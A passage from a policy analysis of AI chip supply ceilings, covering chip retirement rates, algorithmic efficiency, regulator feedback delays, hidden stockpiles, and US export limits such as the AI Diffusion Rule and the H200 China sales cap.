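The 15% in the illustration implies an average working life of a little under seven years. Published estimates of chip life vary a lot, partly because some measure the time until a chip breaks and others the time until it stops being competitive.

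*Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives a low estimate of one to three years for the chips' useful life. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) argues that they last significantly longer than critics claim. Before the AI boom, cloud companies typically assumed that their chips and servers would last about six years, according to the South China Morning Post. Meta's training of its Llama 3 model implies a failure rate of about 9% a year for heavily used chips, according to *Hardware lifecycle, warranty, and retirement for AI data centers*.

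The choice makes a large difference to the ceiling:

| Assumption | Share retired each year | Ceiling that holds 20 million level | Time for the stock to halve with no production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only failures, at the Llama 3 rate | 9% | 1.8 million | 7.3 years |
| The illustration | 15% | 3.0 million | 4.3 years |
| Six-year life | 17% | 3.3 million | 3.8 years |
| Three-year life | 33% | 6.7 million | 1.7 years |

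The lower rates are more plausible under a ceiling. Owners often retire working chips because better ones are available. Goedecke gives the example of a company short of electricity. An Nvidia B100 reportedly draws twice the power of the older A100 but does five times the work, so the company gains by replacing its A100s. If a ceiling made B100s scarce, the company would have reason to keep its A100s running. Rents for old chips rose during the shortage of early 2026, which is consistent with old chips being more worth keeping when new ones are scarce.

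A chip that is no longer used for frontier training doesn't necessarily leave the stock. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) reports that Nvidia, in response to a follow-up question, said buyers on the second-hand market use older chips for inference and other jobs.

The equation also assumes that owners retire the same share of chips every year, which is doubtful for a stock this young. If chips last about six years, most of those sold in 2025 will still be working in 2030. If production stopped completely, the stock would therefore shrink by much less than 15% a year at first, then fall steeply around 2031.

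### Better algorithms do more than retirement can undo

Rising algorithmic efficiency makes every installed chip more useful. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast it improves. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, then fitted this equation:

capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

k measures how much a model gains from more computation, and b measures the quality of its algorithms. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA, because the models in each generation share a training method. The average k was 0.168. b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models across all companies, so the computation needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

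The central estimate is shaky. Depending on which LLaMA generation supplies k, the answer runs from 1 (no improvement at all) to 50.

If production stopped completely, 85% of the chips would be left after a year, and each could do the training work that six did before. The stock could then do 0.85 × 6 = 5.1 times as much training work. To cancel a sixfold gain, the world would have to lose five-sixths of its chips in a year. Retiring 15% of chips a year could cancel an algorithmic gain of only about 18% a year, far less than even the MIRI researchers' threefold estimate.

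Capability on this scale rises with the logarithm of effective computation, so a fivefold increase in computation adds a fixed amount to a model's capability rather than multiplying it by five. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had been improving by 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better algorithms account for about 0.30 of that. The equation gives the other 0.25 if training computation grows about 4.5-fold a year, which matches the trend Epoch AI reports for frontier models.

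A ceiling that kept training computation constant would therefore leave progress at about 0.30 units a year. If production stopped and training runs shrank with the stock by 15% a year, progress would be about 0.27. By this estimate, even a total ban on new chips would only halve the current pace, slowing progress barely more than a ceiling that allowed just enough production to replace retired chips. Both figures are optimistic about how much the limits would slow progress, because the largest developers could keep enlarging their training runs by taking chips from other users.

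Anthropic's chief science officer has since disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*).

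About 32,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. That is 0.2% of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running at the end of 2025. Retirement alone would take decades to shrink the stock enough to make a training run of that size impossible.

### Finding better algorithms takes chips too

The calculation above assumes that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on the chip supply. But researchers need chips to test their ideas. Under a ceiling they would run fewer experiments, so algorithms should improve more slowly as well.

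Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45

If a company doubled both its labour and its research computation, progress would double. If it doubled its labour but a ceiling held its research computation constant, progress would rise by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Halving research computation with the same labour would slow progress by about 27%. Labour here includes work done by AI systems, which also run on chips, so a ceiling could reduce some of the labour too.

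Estimates differ on how much AI contributed to Anthropic's faster progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the company for 11 weeks and found that its models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause and saw no sign of significant bottlenecks. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have had good reason to expand its research computation as AI made its staff more productive, and that counting this expansion brings AI's share below half.

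If Tadepalli is right, chips matter more to algorithmic progress than METR's figure suggests. Tadepalli concludes that regulation should restrict the computation used for research. A production ceiling would do this only indirectly, because companies can move chips from serving customers to research.

Another reason to expect a ceiling to lower the sixfold figure is that some algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 operations and fourfold at 10^25. Researchers measured past progress while training runs were growing, so some of that progress may have depended on the growth. Davidson was asking whether AI could speed up its own development without more hardware, and judged that this effect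 would probably not slow it significantly.

A ceiling would slow algorithmic progress somewhat, and the effect would build up over the years. But for chip retirement to offset that progress, the annual gain from better algorithms would have to fall from sixfold to less than 1.2-fold. Nothing in Tadepalli's model suggests that a stock shrinking by 15% a year would cause a drop that large.

### Capabilities change between reviews

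If a regulator reviewed the ceiling every six months, the interval in the compute reserve proposal, AI would change considerably between reviews. METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

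At that rate, task length grows 3.2-fold in six months. If a model can manage 10-hour tasks at one review, its successor can manage 32-hour tasks at the next. If a worrying result comes out just after a review, officials wait six months to act on it, and a cut in wafer starts takes another four months to reach shipments. Over those ten months, task length grows almost sevenfold.

AI may be improving more slowly in practice than benchmarks indicate. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. OpenAI's internal data show that the length of real tasks its models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. A regulator might tighten the production limit too early if it relied on METR's tests, or too late if it relied on company data.

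Using a measure taken earlier in a model's development has its own problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan objects that those later stages can add a great deal of capability without changing the loss. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the stronger model. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better) but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3.

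More frequent reviews would help only a little. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method took two to three months to detect that the speed of progress had doubled, and it raised an alarm 38% of the time when nothing had changed. Even a regulator who acted on every alarm would have to wait for factories to adjust production.

### How delay makes the stock swing

A regulator could avoid these problems by tying the ceiling to the stock of chips, which changes more slowly than capabilities and is easier to count. The European Union already adjusts its supply of carbon allowances based on the stock of allowances. But a rule based on old measurements can overcorrect, as the following example shows.

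If owners still retire 15% of their chips each year and the regulator wants a stock of 100, the normal ceiling is 15 a year, enough to replace the retired chips. If the stock is too high, the regulator lowers the ceiling by a fraction k of the excess. Because the figures take time to collect, it uses the excess from one year earlier. With k at 0.5 and an excess of 10, the ceiling would fall from 15 to 10.

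Let x be the excess, so that a stock of 110 means x = 10. Putting the rule into the stock equation gives:

next year's x = 0.85 × this year's x − k × last year's x

To see how the excess behaves, suppose that it is multiplied by the same number r every year. Three successive values are then in the proportion 1, r and r², and the equation becomes:

r² = 0.85r − k

The quadratic formula gives:

r = (0.85 ± √(0.7225 − 4k)) / 2

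If k is below 0.7225/4, or about 0.18, the square root is a real number, r lies between 0 and 1, and the excess shrinks steadily. If k is above 0.18, the number under the root is negative, so no real r fits and the stock moves in waves above and below the target. The product of the two solutions is k, so the size of the waves changes by a factor of √k each year, shrinking if k is below 1 and growing if it is above 1.

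The table starts with a stock that has been at 110 for two years.

| Year | k = 0.15 | k = 0.5 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110.0 | 110.0 | 110.0 |
| 1 | 107.0 | 103.5 | 96.5 |
| 2 | 104.5 | 98.0 | 85.0 |
| 3 | 102.7 | 96.5 | 91.5 |
| 4 | 101.7 | 98.1 | 110.7 |
| 5 | 101.0 | 100.1 | 119.3 |
| 6 | 100.6 | 101.0 | 103.6 |

A k of 0.5 might be acceptable, because it removes the excess quickly and overshoots by only 3.5 units. The most natural rule is to cut production by the full excess, but that means setting k to 1, and the oscillations then never fade.

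Delay causes most of the overshoot. If the regulator could use this year's excess, it could set k as high as 0.85 without overshooting. If its figures were two years old, the stock would start to swing at a k of about 0.09, and the swings would grow over time if k were above about 0.66.

Real swings could not grow forever, because a ceiling can't go below zero and factories can't expand quickly, but they would still disrupt production. In the last column, the yearly ceilings are 3, 3, 19, 33, 25 and 2. A manufacturer that had shut its production lines in the first two years could not make 33 units in the fourth, so the stock would probably stay below the target for longer than the table shows. This is a reason to prefer a small k and to limit how much the ceiling can change in one year.

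### Stockpiles the regulator can't see

All of this assumes that the regulator knows the size of the stock. Suppose companies have 100 units running and another 20 hidden in storage. The regulator sees 100, concludes the stock is on target and sets the ceiling at 15. When the companies install the hidden chips, the measured stock rises to 120 with no increase in production. With k at 0.5, the rule cuts the next ceiling from 15 to 5, and manufacturers lose two-thirds of their output because of chips they sold years before.

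Hidden chips also distort the estimate of d. If owners report retiring 20 units a year but retire only 15 and keep five, a replacement rule allows 20 new units. The official stock stays at 100 while the real stock grows by about five units a year. The draft treaty's requirement for certified destruction would guard against this.

A stock-based rule gives companies a reason to hide chips, since a lower measured stock means a higher ceiling. They may also buy early if they expect the ceiling to tighten. Some of those chips would sit unused for a while, so a count of working hardware would miss them.

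Most of the stock should be fairly easy to find. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The rest is harder to find. It includes roughly 4.5 million chips with no known corporate owner, which are not necessarily hidden but amount to more than a year's production under the 3 million ceiling that would keep the stock constant. Knowing who bought a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's database of chip clusters covers only 10–20% of the world's total, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI*.

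Small errors in the chip count matter more now that training needs less computation. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong comment, argues that Kaplan's disclosure is bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because unmonitored clusters may soon be dangerous. A reply points out that Anthropic's figure covers most of its 2026 models, and that the strongest may have used more. Still, if a regulator missed 1% of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, the missing 200,000 could run six training runs of 10^26 operations at once, each taking about three months.

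## US chip allocations by country and the proposed rolling threshold

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, set the most detailed ceilings any government has written for AI chips. It limited how many chips most foreign countries could import. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the rule in the last days of the Biden administration. BIS had to settle many of the questions a production ceiling would also raise, such as which unit to count in, how fast to raise the limits and who could get more.

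### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. Companies based in 18 allied countries, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could import chips without a licence if they promised to follow rules on use and resale. For Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, BIS kept its policy of refusing almost all sales. Every other country, including India, Brazil, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, fell into a middle group with numerical limits.

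Each country in the middle group could receive 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so this comes to

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

The law firm Perkins Coie reaches the same figure in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A country that bought the faster B200 would have reached its limit at about 22,000 chips. BIS would normally have approved licences up to the limit and refused them after that.

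The limit applied to a country's installed chips, excluding those that arrived before 2025. When a chip failed or its owner sold it abroad, the country could import a replacement. A country at its limit that lost 15% of its chips a year could therefore keep importing about 7,500 H100s annually. BIS planned to track the totals using the purchase orders attached to licence applications, which wouldn't show when chips wore out.

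Small orders did not count towards a country's allocation. Any buyer in the middle group could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

A company that wanted far more chips could apply to become a "national validated end user". It had to meet strict security standards, and its government needed an arrangement with the United States. An approved company received its own allowance in each country where it operated, separate from the national one.

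| Limit | Million TPP | H100s | or B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 750 |
| One country, 2025–27 | 790 | 50,000 | 22,000 |
| One country with government assurances | 1,580 | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| One validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 | 18,000 |
| The same company, early 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 | 53,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 141,000 |

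The company allowances were much larger than the national ones. Three validated companies in the same country could have held a total of 960,000 H100s in 2027, about 19 times the country's allocation. The national limit mainly affected buyers who couldn't or wouldn't go through validation, and it gave them a strong incentive to seek it.

Cloud companies from the United States and its allies could get a similar status that covered most of the world. A validated company could keep no more than 25% of its computing capacity outside the allied countries and no more than 7% in any one non-allied country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its capacity in the United States.

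### Automatic and bargained changes

BIS fixed some of the increases in advance and left others to negotiation.

| Change | What would cause it | How it was decided |
|---|---|---|
| A validated company's allowance rises eightfold by 2027 | The calendar | Schedule in the rule |
| A country at its limit imports replacements | Chips fail, go missing or leave | Automatic |
| An allied cloud company installs more chips abroad | Its total capacity grows | Automatic, by percentage |
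| A country's allocation rises by up to 100% | Its government promises to protect the chips | Bargained |
| A company gains validated status | An application and a deal between governments | Bargained |
| BIS sets limits for the years after 2027 | An annual review by four departments | Discretionary |

The company schedule was automatic, but it didn't adjust to changing conditions. BIS estimated how large a cluster the most advanced models would require and set the allowance about 12 months behind that estimate. The figures imply that it expected frontier developers to need about 120,000 H100s in early 2025 and 320,000 a year later. If the largest clusters had grown faster than BIS expected, validated companies would have fallen further behind than it intended. Slower growth would have let them catch up.

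The percentage limits were closer to an adjustment rule because they tied the ceiling to a measured quantity. A company with two million H100-equivalents could put 140,000 in one middle-group country, and if it doubled its total, it could put 280,000 there without anyone having to meet to approve the increase. BIS would also have had reasonably good numbers, since validated companies had to report every February and August how many chips they had at each site and how many they had lost.

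The national allocation was fixed at 790 million TPP for three years unless a government negotiated an increase, and BIS's published list of governments that had done so was empty. For later years, the Departments of Commerce, State, Energy and Defense would review the limits annually. BIS declined to give figures beyond 2027 because security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry were changing. Those reasons correspond roughly to three of the four signals that might move a production ceiling (risk, geopolitics and demand), but BIS did not say how much weight each would get.

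### Arguments for and against the rule

BIS worried about diversion through third countries. Chinese companies had reportedly used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips where no licence was required. A worldwide licence requirement would let officials see large purchases before the chips were shipped, and a national limit would cap how many could be diverted through a poorly policed country.

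The exemption for small orders weakened this protection. Thirty apparently unrelated buyers could have imported 51,000 H100s in a year, more than a country's three-year allocation, without any of the chips counting toward that allocation. BIS tried to prevent this by counting all the subsidiaries of one parent company as a single buyer and requiring exporters to report shipments above about 200 H100s. These rules would have stopped careless smugglers, but perhaps not those who could hide who owned the buyers.

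BIS also wanted the largest clusters to be in countries it trusted. It argued that keeping the rest of the world about a generation behind would give developers time to understand each new model's risks and prepare safeguards before others could train something similar. People in the middle group could still use the most advanced American models over the internet, so they would lose less from the chip limits than it might seem.

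BIS meant the national allocation to allow any model short of the frontier, but its size now looks less well suited to this goal. If 50,000 H100s ran at 40% of their rated speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days. That is more computation than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took to train. Developers also need chips for other work, so a country with 50,000 H100s wouldn't necessarily have produced a competitor to Claude, but the limit would have been a much weaker barrier than BIS expected.

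Several allies disliked being put in the middle group. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list of 18, so Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, faced the same numerical limit as Kazakhstan. The European Commission objected publicly on the day of the announcement. The limit also did not vary with population or demand, so India and Malta were each entitled to 50,000 H100s.

Large technology and semiconductor companies criticised the rule before it was published, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025). The American chip industry's trade association warned that it would hand important markets to foreign competitors. Those competitors seem unlikely to have taken the markets quickly. The Commerce Department later projected that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and China's own AI developers wanted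 those chips. Four countries together could have imported that many H100s under the rule. The warning is more persuasive over a longer period, because a country that expected to hit an American limit in 2027 would have had a reason to help a Chinese supplier get established before then.

### Withdrawal before enforcement

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, told its enforcement officials to ignore it in the meantime and promised a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

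The rule had already affected companies' planning. In January, Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) advised clients to immediately start assessing how the rule would affect their AI projects and preparing the procedures they would need to get licences. The law firm expected the concerns behind the rule to outlast the change of president. The advice was sensible, but most of the work it recommended turned out to be unnecessary.

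The four-month delay also gave buyers in the middle group a reason to order early, because many of them could import without a licence until May 15. BIS said it would count exports from January onward against the national limits, which should have reduced the advantage of ordering early. But it planned to count them using licences, which many of those buyers did not yet need. There are no figures on how much early buying took place.

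The withdrawal removed both the limits and the three-year schedule, which BIS had published so that companies could predict what they would be allowed to buy. Data centres take years to plan and build. A developer designing one in Malaysia in 2025 no longer faced a ceiling, but it knew that a replacement was coming and did not know its terms. A sensible developer may respond to that uncertainty by buying chips as early as possible, which works against a government's effort to limit the stock.

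The legal position also remained unclear. The Diffusion Rule was still on the books, and companies were unsure whether its partial withdrawal had affected a 2023 requirement covering foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China and other embargoed countries. BIS did not confirm that the 2023 requirement still applied until May 31, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026). The formal repeal of the Diffusion Rule came in a rule on remote access to chips that took effect on November 19, 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. This was 18 months after BIS said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

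### A limit that follows China's own chips

In August 2025, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), proposed a different way to adjust export limits. In a letter to the commerce secretary, he called for a "rolling technical threshold" (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Under this proposal, American companies could sell chips to China that were at most slightly better than the best ones China could make itself in commercially relevant numbers.

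Moolenaar argued against limits based on American technology, such as letting China buy America's fourth-best chip or one with half the performance of the best. Under such a limit, China gets better chips whenever Nvidia improves its products, even if Chinese manufacturers have made no progress. Under the rolling threshold, China would get better American chips only when its own chips improved. American companies could keep their Chinese customers, who would have less reason to switch to Huawei, and China's AI developers would stay well behind.

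BIS would define the threshold using four measurements it already uses: TPP, performance density (roughly, processing power per unit of chip area), the speed of connections between chips, and memory bandwidth. The intelligence agencies would assess China's chips and manufacturing capacity every year, with medium or high confidence, and BIS would update the threshold to match.

A buyer can also gain computing power by using a larger number of weaker chips. Moolenaar therefore proposed a second limit, which would cap China's total computing capacity, from both domestic and imported chips, at 10% of America's. BIS could refuse a licence for a sale that would take China over that share. He also wanted the technical threshold to apply when Chinese companies rented American chips through the cloud, and he wanted American buyers to have priority over Chinese ones.

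The letter compares Huawei's projected 200,000 chips with about 14 million that US companies were deploying in 2025. If every chip had the same capacity and the 10% limit applied to each year's new chips, the calculation would be:

permitted exports = 10% of new US chips − China's own output

= 1,400,000 − 200,000 = 1,200,000 chips

A limit that sounds severe would have let American companies sell China six times as many chips as Huawei was expected to make. If the exported chips were weaker than the average American chip, the companies could have sold even more.

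How many chips could be sold to China depends heavily on whether the 10% limit applies to new chips or to the whole installed stock, and the letter is unclear on this. It describes the limit in terms of total capacity but calculates China's share by adding production to sales. If the whole stock counted and China already had more than 10% of America's capacity, no sales would be legal until the United States had built enough to bring that share below 10%.

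Under either version, the ceiling would rise with American capacity. If the American stock tripled, as the world's did in 2025, China's permitted stock would triple too. That suits a policy of staying ahead of China, but it would do little to address the concerns of a government worried about how powerful AI is becoming everywhere.

### Uncertain estimates and reasons to mislead

The aggregate limit requires an estimate of how many chips China makes, and an error in that estimate matters ten times as much as an error of the same size in the American figure. If officials overlook 100,000 Chinese chips, they permit 100,000 too many exports, whereas overcounting American chips by 100,000 permits only 10,000 too many.

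| New US chips | China's own output | Permitted exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 200,000 | 1.2 million |
| 14 million | 600,000 | 800,000 |
| 14 million | 1.4 million | None |
| 7 million | 200,000 | 500,000 |

The last row matters because the 14 million figure may be too high for this purpose. Epoch AI's estimates imply that manufacturers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents worldwide in 2025. The two figures use different units, and only Epoch AI's measures computing capacity, which Moolenaar wants to limit.

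China would have two reasons to mislead the analysts. Exaggerating the performance of its best chip would raise the technical threshold, and understating its total output would leave more room for imports. China would be limited in how far it could do both, because a chip affects the threshold only once it is in production at "commercially relevant" scale. But Huawei could show enough of its best chips to meet that requirement and not disclose the rest of its output. The letter does not say how many chips would count as commercially relevant.

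American companies would also have an interest in the outcome. Nvidia could sell better products to China if officials believed Huawei was catching up, while American AI developers would benefit if officials believed the opposite. Most of the evidence would be classified, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether an assessment had changed because of new information or lobbying.

Requiring at least medium confidence offers some protection against a bad estimate. If the agencies can't reach that level, the obvious choice would be to keep the old threshold. But if China's chips had improved a lot in the meantime, American companies would lose the sales the policy was supposed to preserve. If BIS instead overestimated Huawei, it could lower the threshold later, but it couldn't take back the chips it had already let China buy.

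Even accurate measurements might not show how useful a chip is. Moolenaar's letter cites a Financial Times report that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Huawei chips and failed because of persistent technical problems. He uses this as evidence that China still depends on American hardware, but it is also a problem for his threshold. An American chip with the same four measurements as Huawei's best might be far more valuable to DeepSeek because it works reliably and has better software. American chips that match China's on paper could therefore improve China's capabilities by more than the "marginal" amount he intended.

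For China, the Commerce Department instead set fixed performance limits in a January 2026 rule that made sales of Nvidia's H200 possible (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

### The draft global rules of March 2026

The promised replacement for the Diffusion Rule seemed to be coming in early 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that Commerce officials had drafted regulations that would require companies to get American permission for virtually all AI chip exports.

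The conditions would have become stricter as orders grew. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes the tiers in terms of Nvidia's GB300, which is newer than the B200. Orders of up to 1,000 chips would have gone through a quick approval process. Buyers of medium-sized clusters would have needed clearance before applying for a licence, and might have had to disclose their business activities and accept visits from American inspectors. Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* reports that foreign companies wanting up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their governments.

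At 200,000 chips or more, the United States could ask for investment, but accounts differ on how firm this was. Tom's Hardware describes a commitment to invest in American AI infrastructure alongside security talks between governments. Reuters, which saw a document, reported that officials were considering either investment or security guarantees.

As reported, these tiers set what a buyer had to do to get chips, and none of them capped a country's total. Their chip counts also understate their size relative to the Diffusion Rule's limits, because the chips were faster. If a GB300 is at least as fast as a B200, 200,000 GB300s are equivalent to at least 460,000 H100s, over 40% more than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a validated company to install in one country in 2027.

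The investment condition had a precedent in the United Arab Emirates. Recent licences for Nvidia and Cerebras, another American AI chip company, to supply the country required it to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. Tom's Hardware argues that the same terms would make chips twice as expensive for other countries, which is slightly exaggerated because the buyer would own the American investment and might profit from it. But a buyer planning a $10 billion data centre would have to raise $20 billion, which is much easier for a wealthy Gulf state than for Indonesia or Kenya.

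Investment is also a poor substitute for security conditions. Paying for a data centre in Texas does not make a country better at preventing smuggling at home. Nor would the condition reduce the number of chips in use, since the American data centre needs chips too. With factories already running at full capacity, each large foreign order would add a second buyer competing for the same supply. The condition makes more sense as a way for the United States to profit from its control over a scarce product, and it would give officials a financial reason to approve big sales they might otherwise question.

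The Commerce Department confirmed on March 5 that it was discussing how to formalise the approach it had used in the Middle East. It denied bringing back the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". Since February 26, the draft rule had been with the White House office that reviews regulations. On March 13, that office's website changed to show that the department had withdrawn it. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) found no explanation on the site, and an official said only that the proposal had been a draft and the discussions preliminary. A former official told Reuters (Freifeld, 2026) that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration about how to combine global AI dominance with national security.

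The draft never became a rule. When BIS replaced the Diffusion Rule in November, it dropped the worldwide licence requirement in favour of controls on particular countries and data centres. Investment conditions appear to remain only in individually negotiated deals, such as the one with the Emirates.

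## The H200 sales limit between the United States and China

BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule's country limits, but since January 2026 it has limited the number of Nvidia H200s that American companies can sell to China to half the number sold in the United States. Companies have applied for licences under this limit, officials have granted or refused them, and some chips have reached Chinese buyers, so there is at least a partial record of how such a limit works. China also had its own, lower limit.

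### The ban on the H20 and its reversal

The dispute began with a weaker chip, the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with earlier US restrictions on sales to China. Asia Financial's *China Scrambles for Nvidia's H20 Chips as Trump ‘Reverses’ Curbs* recounts an NPR report that the Trump administration shelved a plan to restrict the H20 after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago. But later in April 2025 the government blocked unlicensed H20 sales to China, and Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for H20 stock and purchase commitments.

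In mid-July, a few days after Huang met Trump, officials told Nvidia they would approve the licences after all. *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) connects the reversal to a trade truce in which China agreed to sell more rare-earth minerals. Trump's negotiators had insisted the H20 was not up for discussion, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then described the restrictions as "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". In August, Trump said the government would take 15% of the revenue from licensed H20 sales.

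Chinese companies rushed to order, and Nvidia promised them about 700,000 chips. Then Beijing told the companies to stop buying, citing security concerns. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that Nvidia halted production and that unused dies remained at Amkor, one of its packaging partners. Nvidia had few other places to sell the H20 because buyers elsewhere could get better chips.

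### A 25% payment and a 50% limit

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20. The US government would receive 25% of the revenue. BIS issued the rule on January 13, 2026, and it took effect two days later.

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects the 25% through an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the rule requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test them before they go to China. They therefore have to enter the United States first, and a proclamation of January 14 imposed the tariff on them. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026) estimates that this could raise at most $6.75 billion. It also says the arrangement would probably not survive a court challenge, though Nvidia and AMD benefit from it and are unlikely to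 bring one.

To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies easily, but the B200 is far too fast. AMD's MI325X barely qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS appears to have set the limits with particular products in mind. Unlike Moolenaar's rolling threshold, these limits stay fixed until BIS changes them, regardless of what chips China learns to make.

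The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse H200 sales to China with case-by-case review for exporters that meet all its conditions. Officials can still refuse these exporters a licence. Among other things, an exporter must show that the buyer is not military, describe how the buyer will screen its own customers, and list any users in China and seven other places who would rent time on the chips remotely.

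The limit itself is a simple formula:

maximum total sales to China and Macau = 0.5 × total US sales of the same chip

Both totals cover the period from the chip's first commercial sale in the United States to the date of the application, and US sales count only if the customer will use the chips in the country. The totals are in chips in the rule's introduction and in total processing performance (TPP) in the regulation, but the result is the same for a single chip model.

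### A limit that can rise but never fall

Past sales cannot shrink, so the limit cannot either. It rises by one chip for every two that US customers buy, and it levels off once they move to newer products. In this invented example, US customers have already bought 1.7 million H200s and then gradually lose interest:

| Quarter | US sales that quarter | Total US sales | Limit on total sales to China |
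|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1,700,000 | 850,000 |
| 1 | 200,000 | 1,900,000 | 950,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 2,020,000 | 1,010,000 |
| 4 | 0 | 2,020,000 | 1,010,000 |

This makes the formula a poor safety measure. If smuggling increased or a new model proved dangerous, the limit would stay the same, and officials could respond only by refusing licences or rewriting the rule. The formula also ignores chips being retired. If US owners retired 15% of their H200s a year, their stock would fall from 1.7 million to 850,000 in a little over four years, and China could by then have as many working H200s as the United States.

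But H200s make up a shrinking share of American computing capacity. The Center for a New American Security's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) points out that if US capacity keeps tripling each year while exports to China stay fixed, the American lead will widen. The formula would be much looser for a current product. If it had been applied to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, China's allowance would have grown with every large order from an American data centre.

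### How large the limit was

CNAS estimated that the rule would let Nvidia sell China up to 850,000 H200s. The calculation starts from Epoch AI's figure of 4.3 million Hopper chips, mainly H100s and H200s, sold by the end of 2025. The H200 reached customers only in the second quarter of 2024, so CNAS attributed about two million of the sales to it. It then assumed that 85% went to US customers:

2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

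The 85% comes from data on where the world's large AI clusters were in early 2025. The United States had 74.4% of the capacity, and other countries except China had 11.5%. The US share of capacity outside China was therefore about 87%, which CNAS rounded down. But this is the US share of all computing capacity, and its share of H200 sales may have been different. If US customers bought only 75% of the H200s, the limit would be 750,000.

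Adding the MI325X raises the estimate to 890,000 H200-equivalents. If BIS also licensed the H100 and every other chip that newly qualified, the total would be 2.3 million. But CNAS expected approvals only for the two chips on which the government would collect its 25%.

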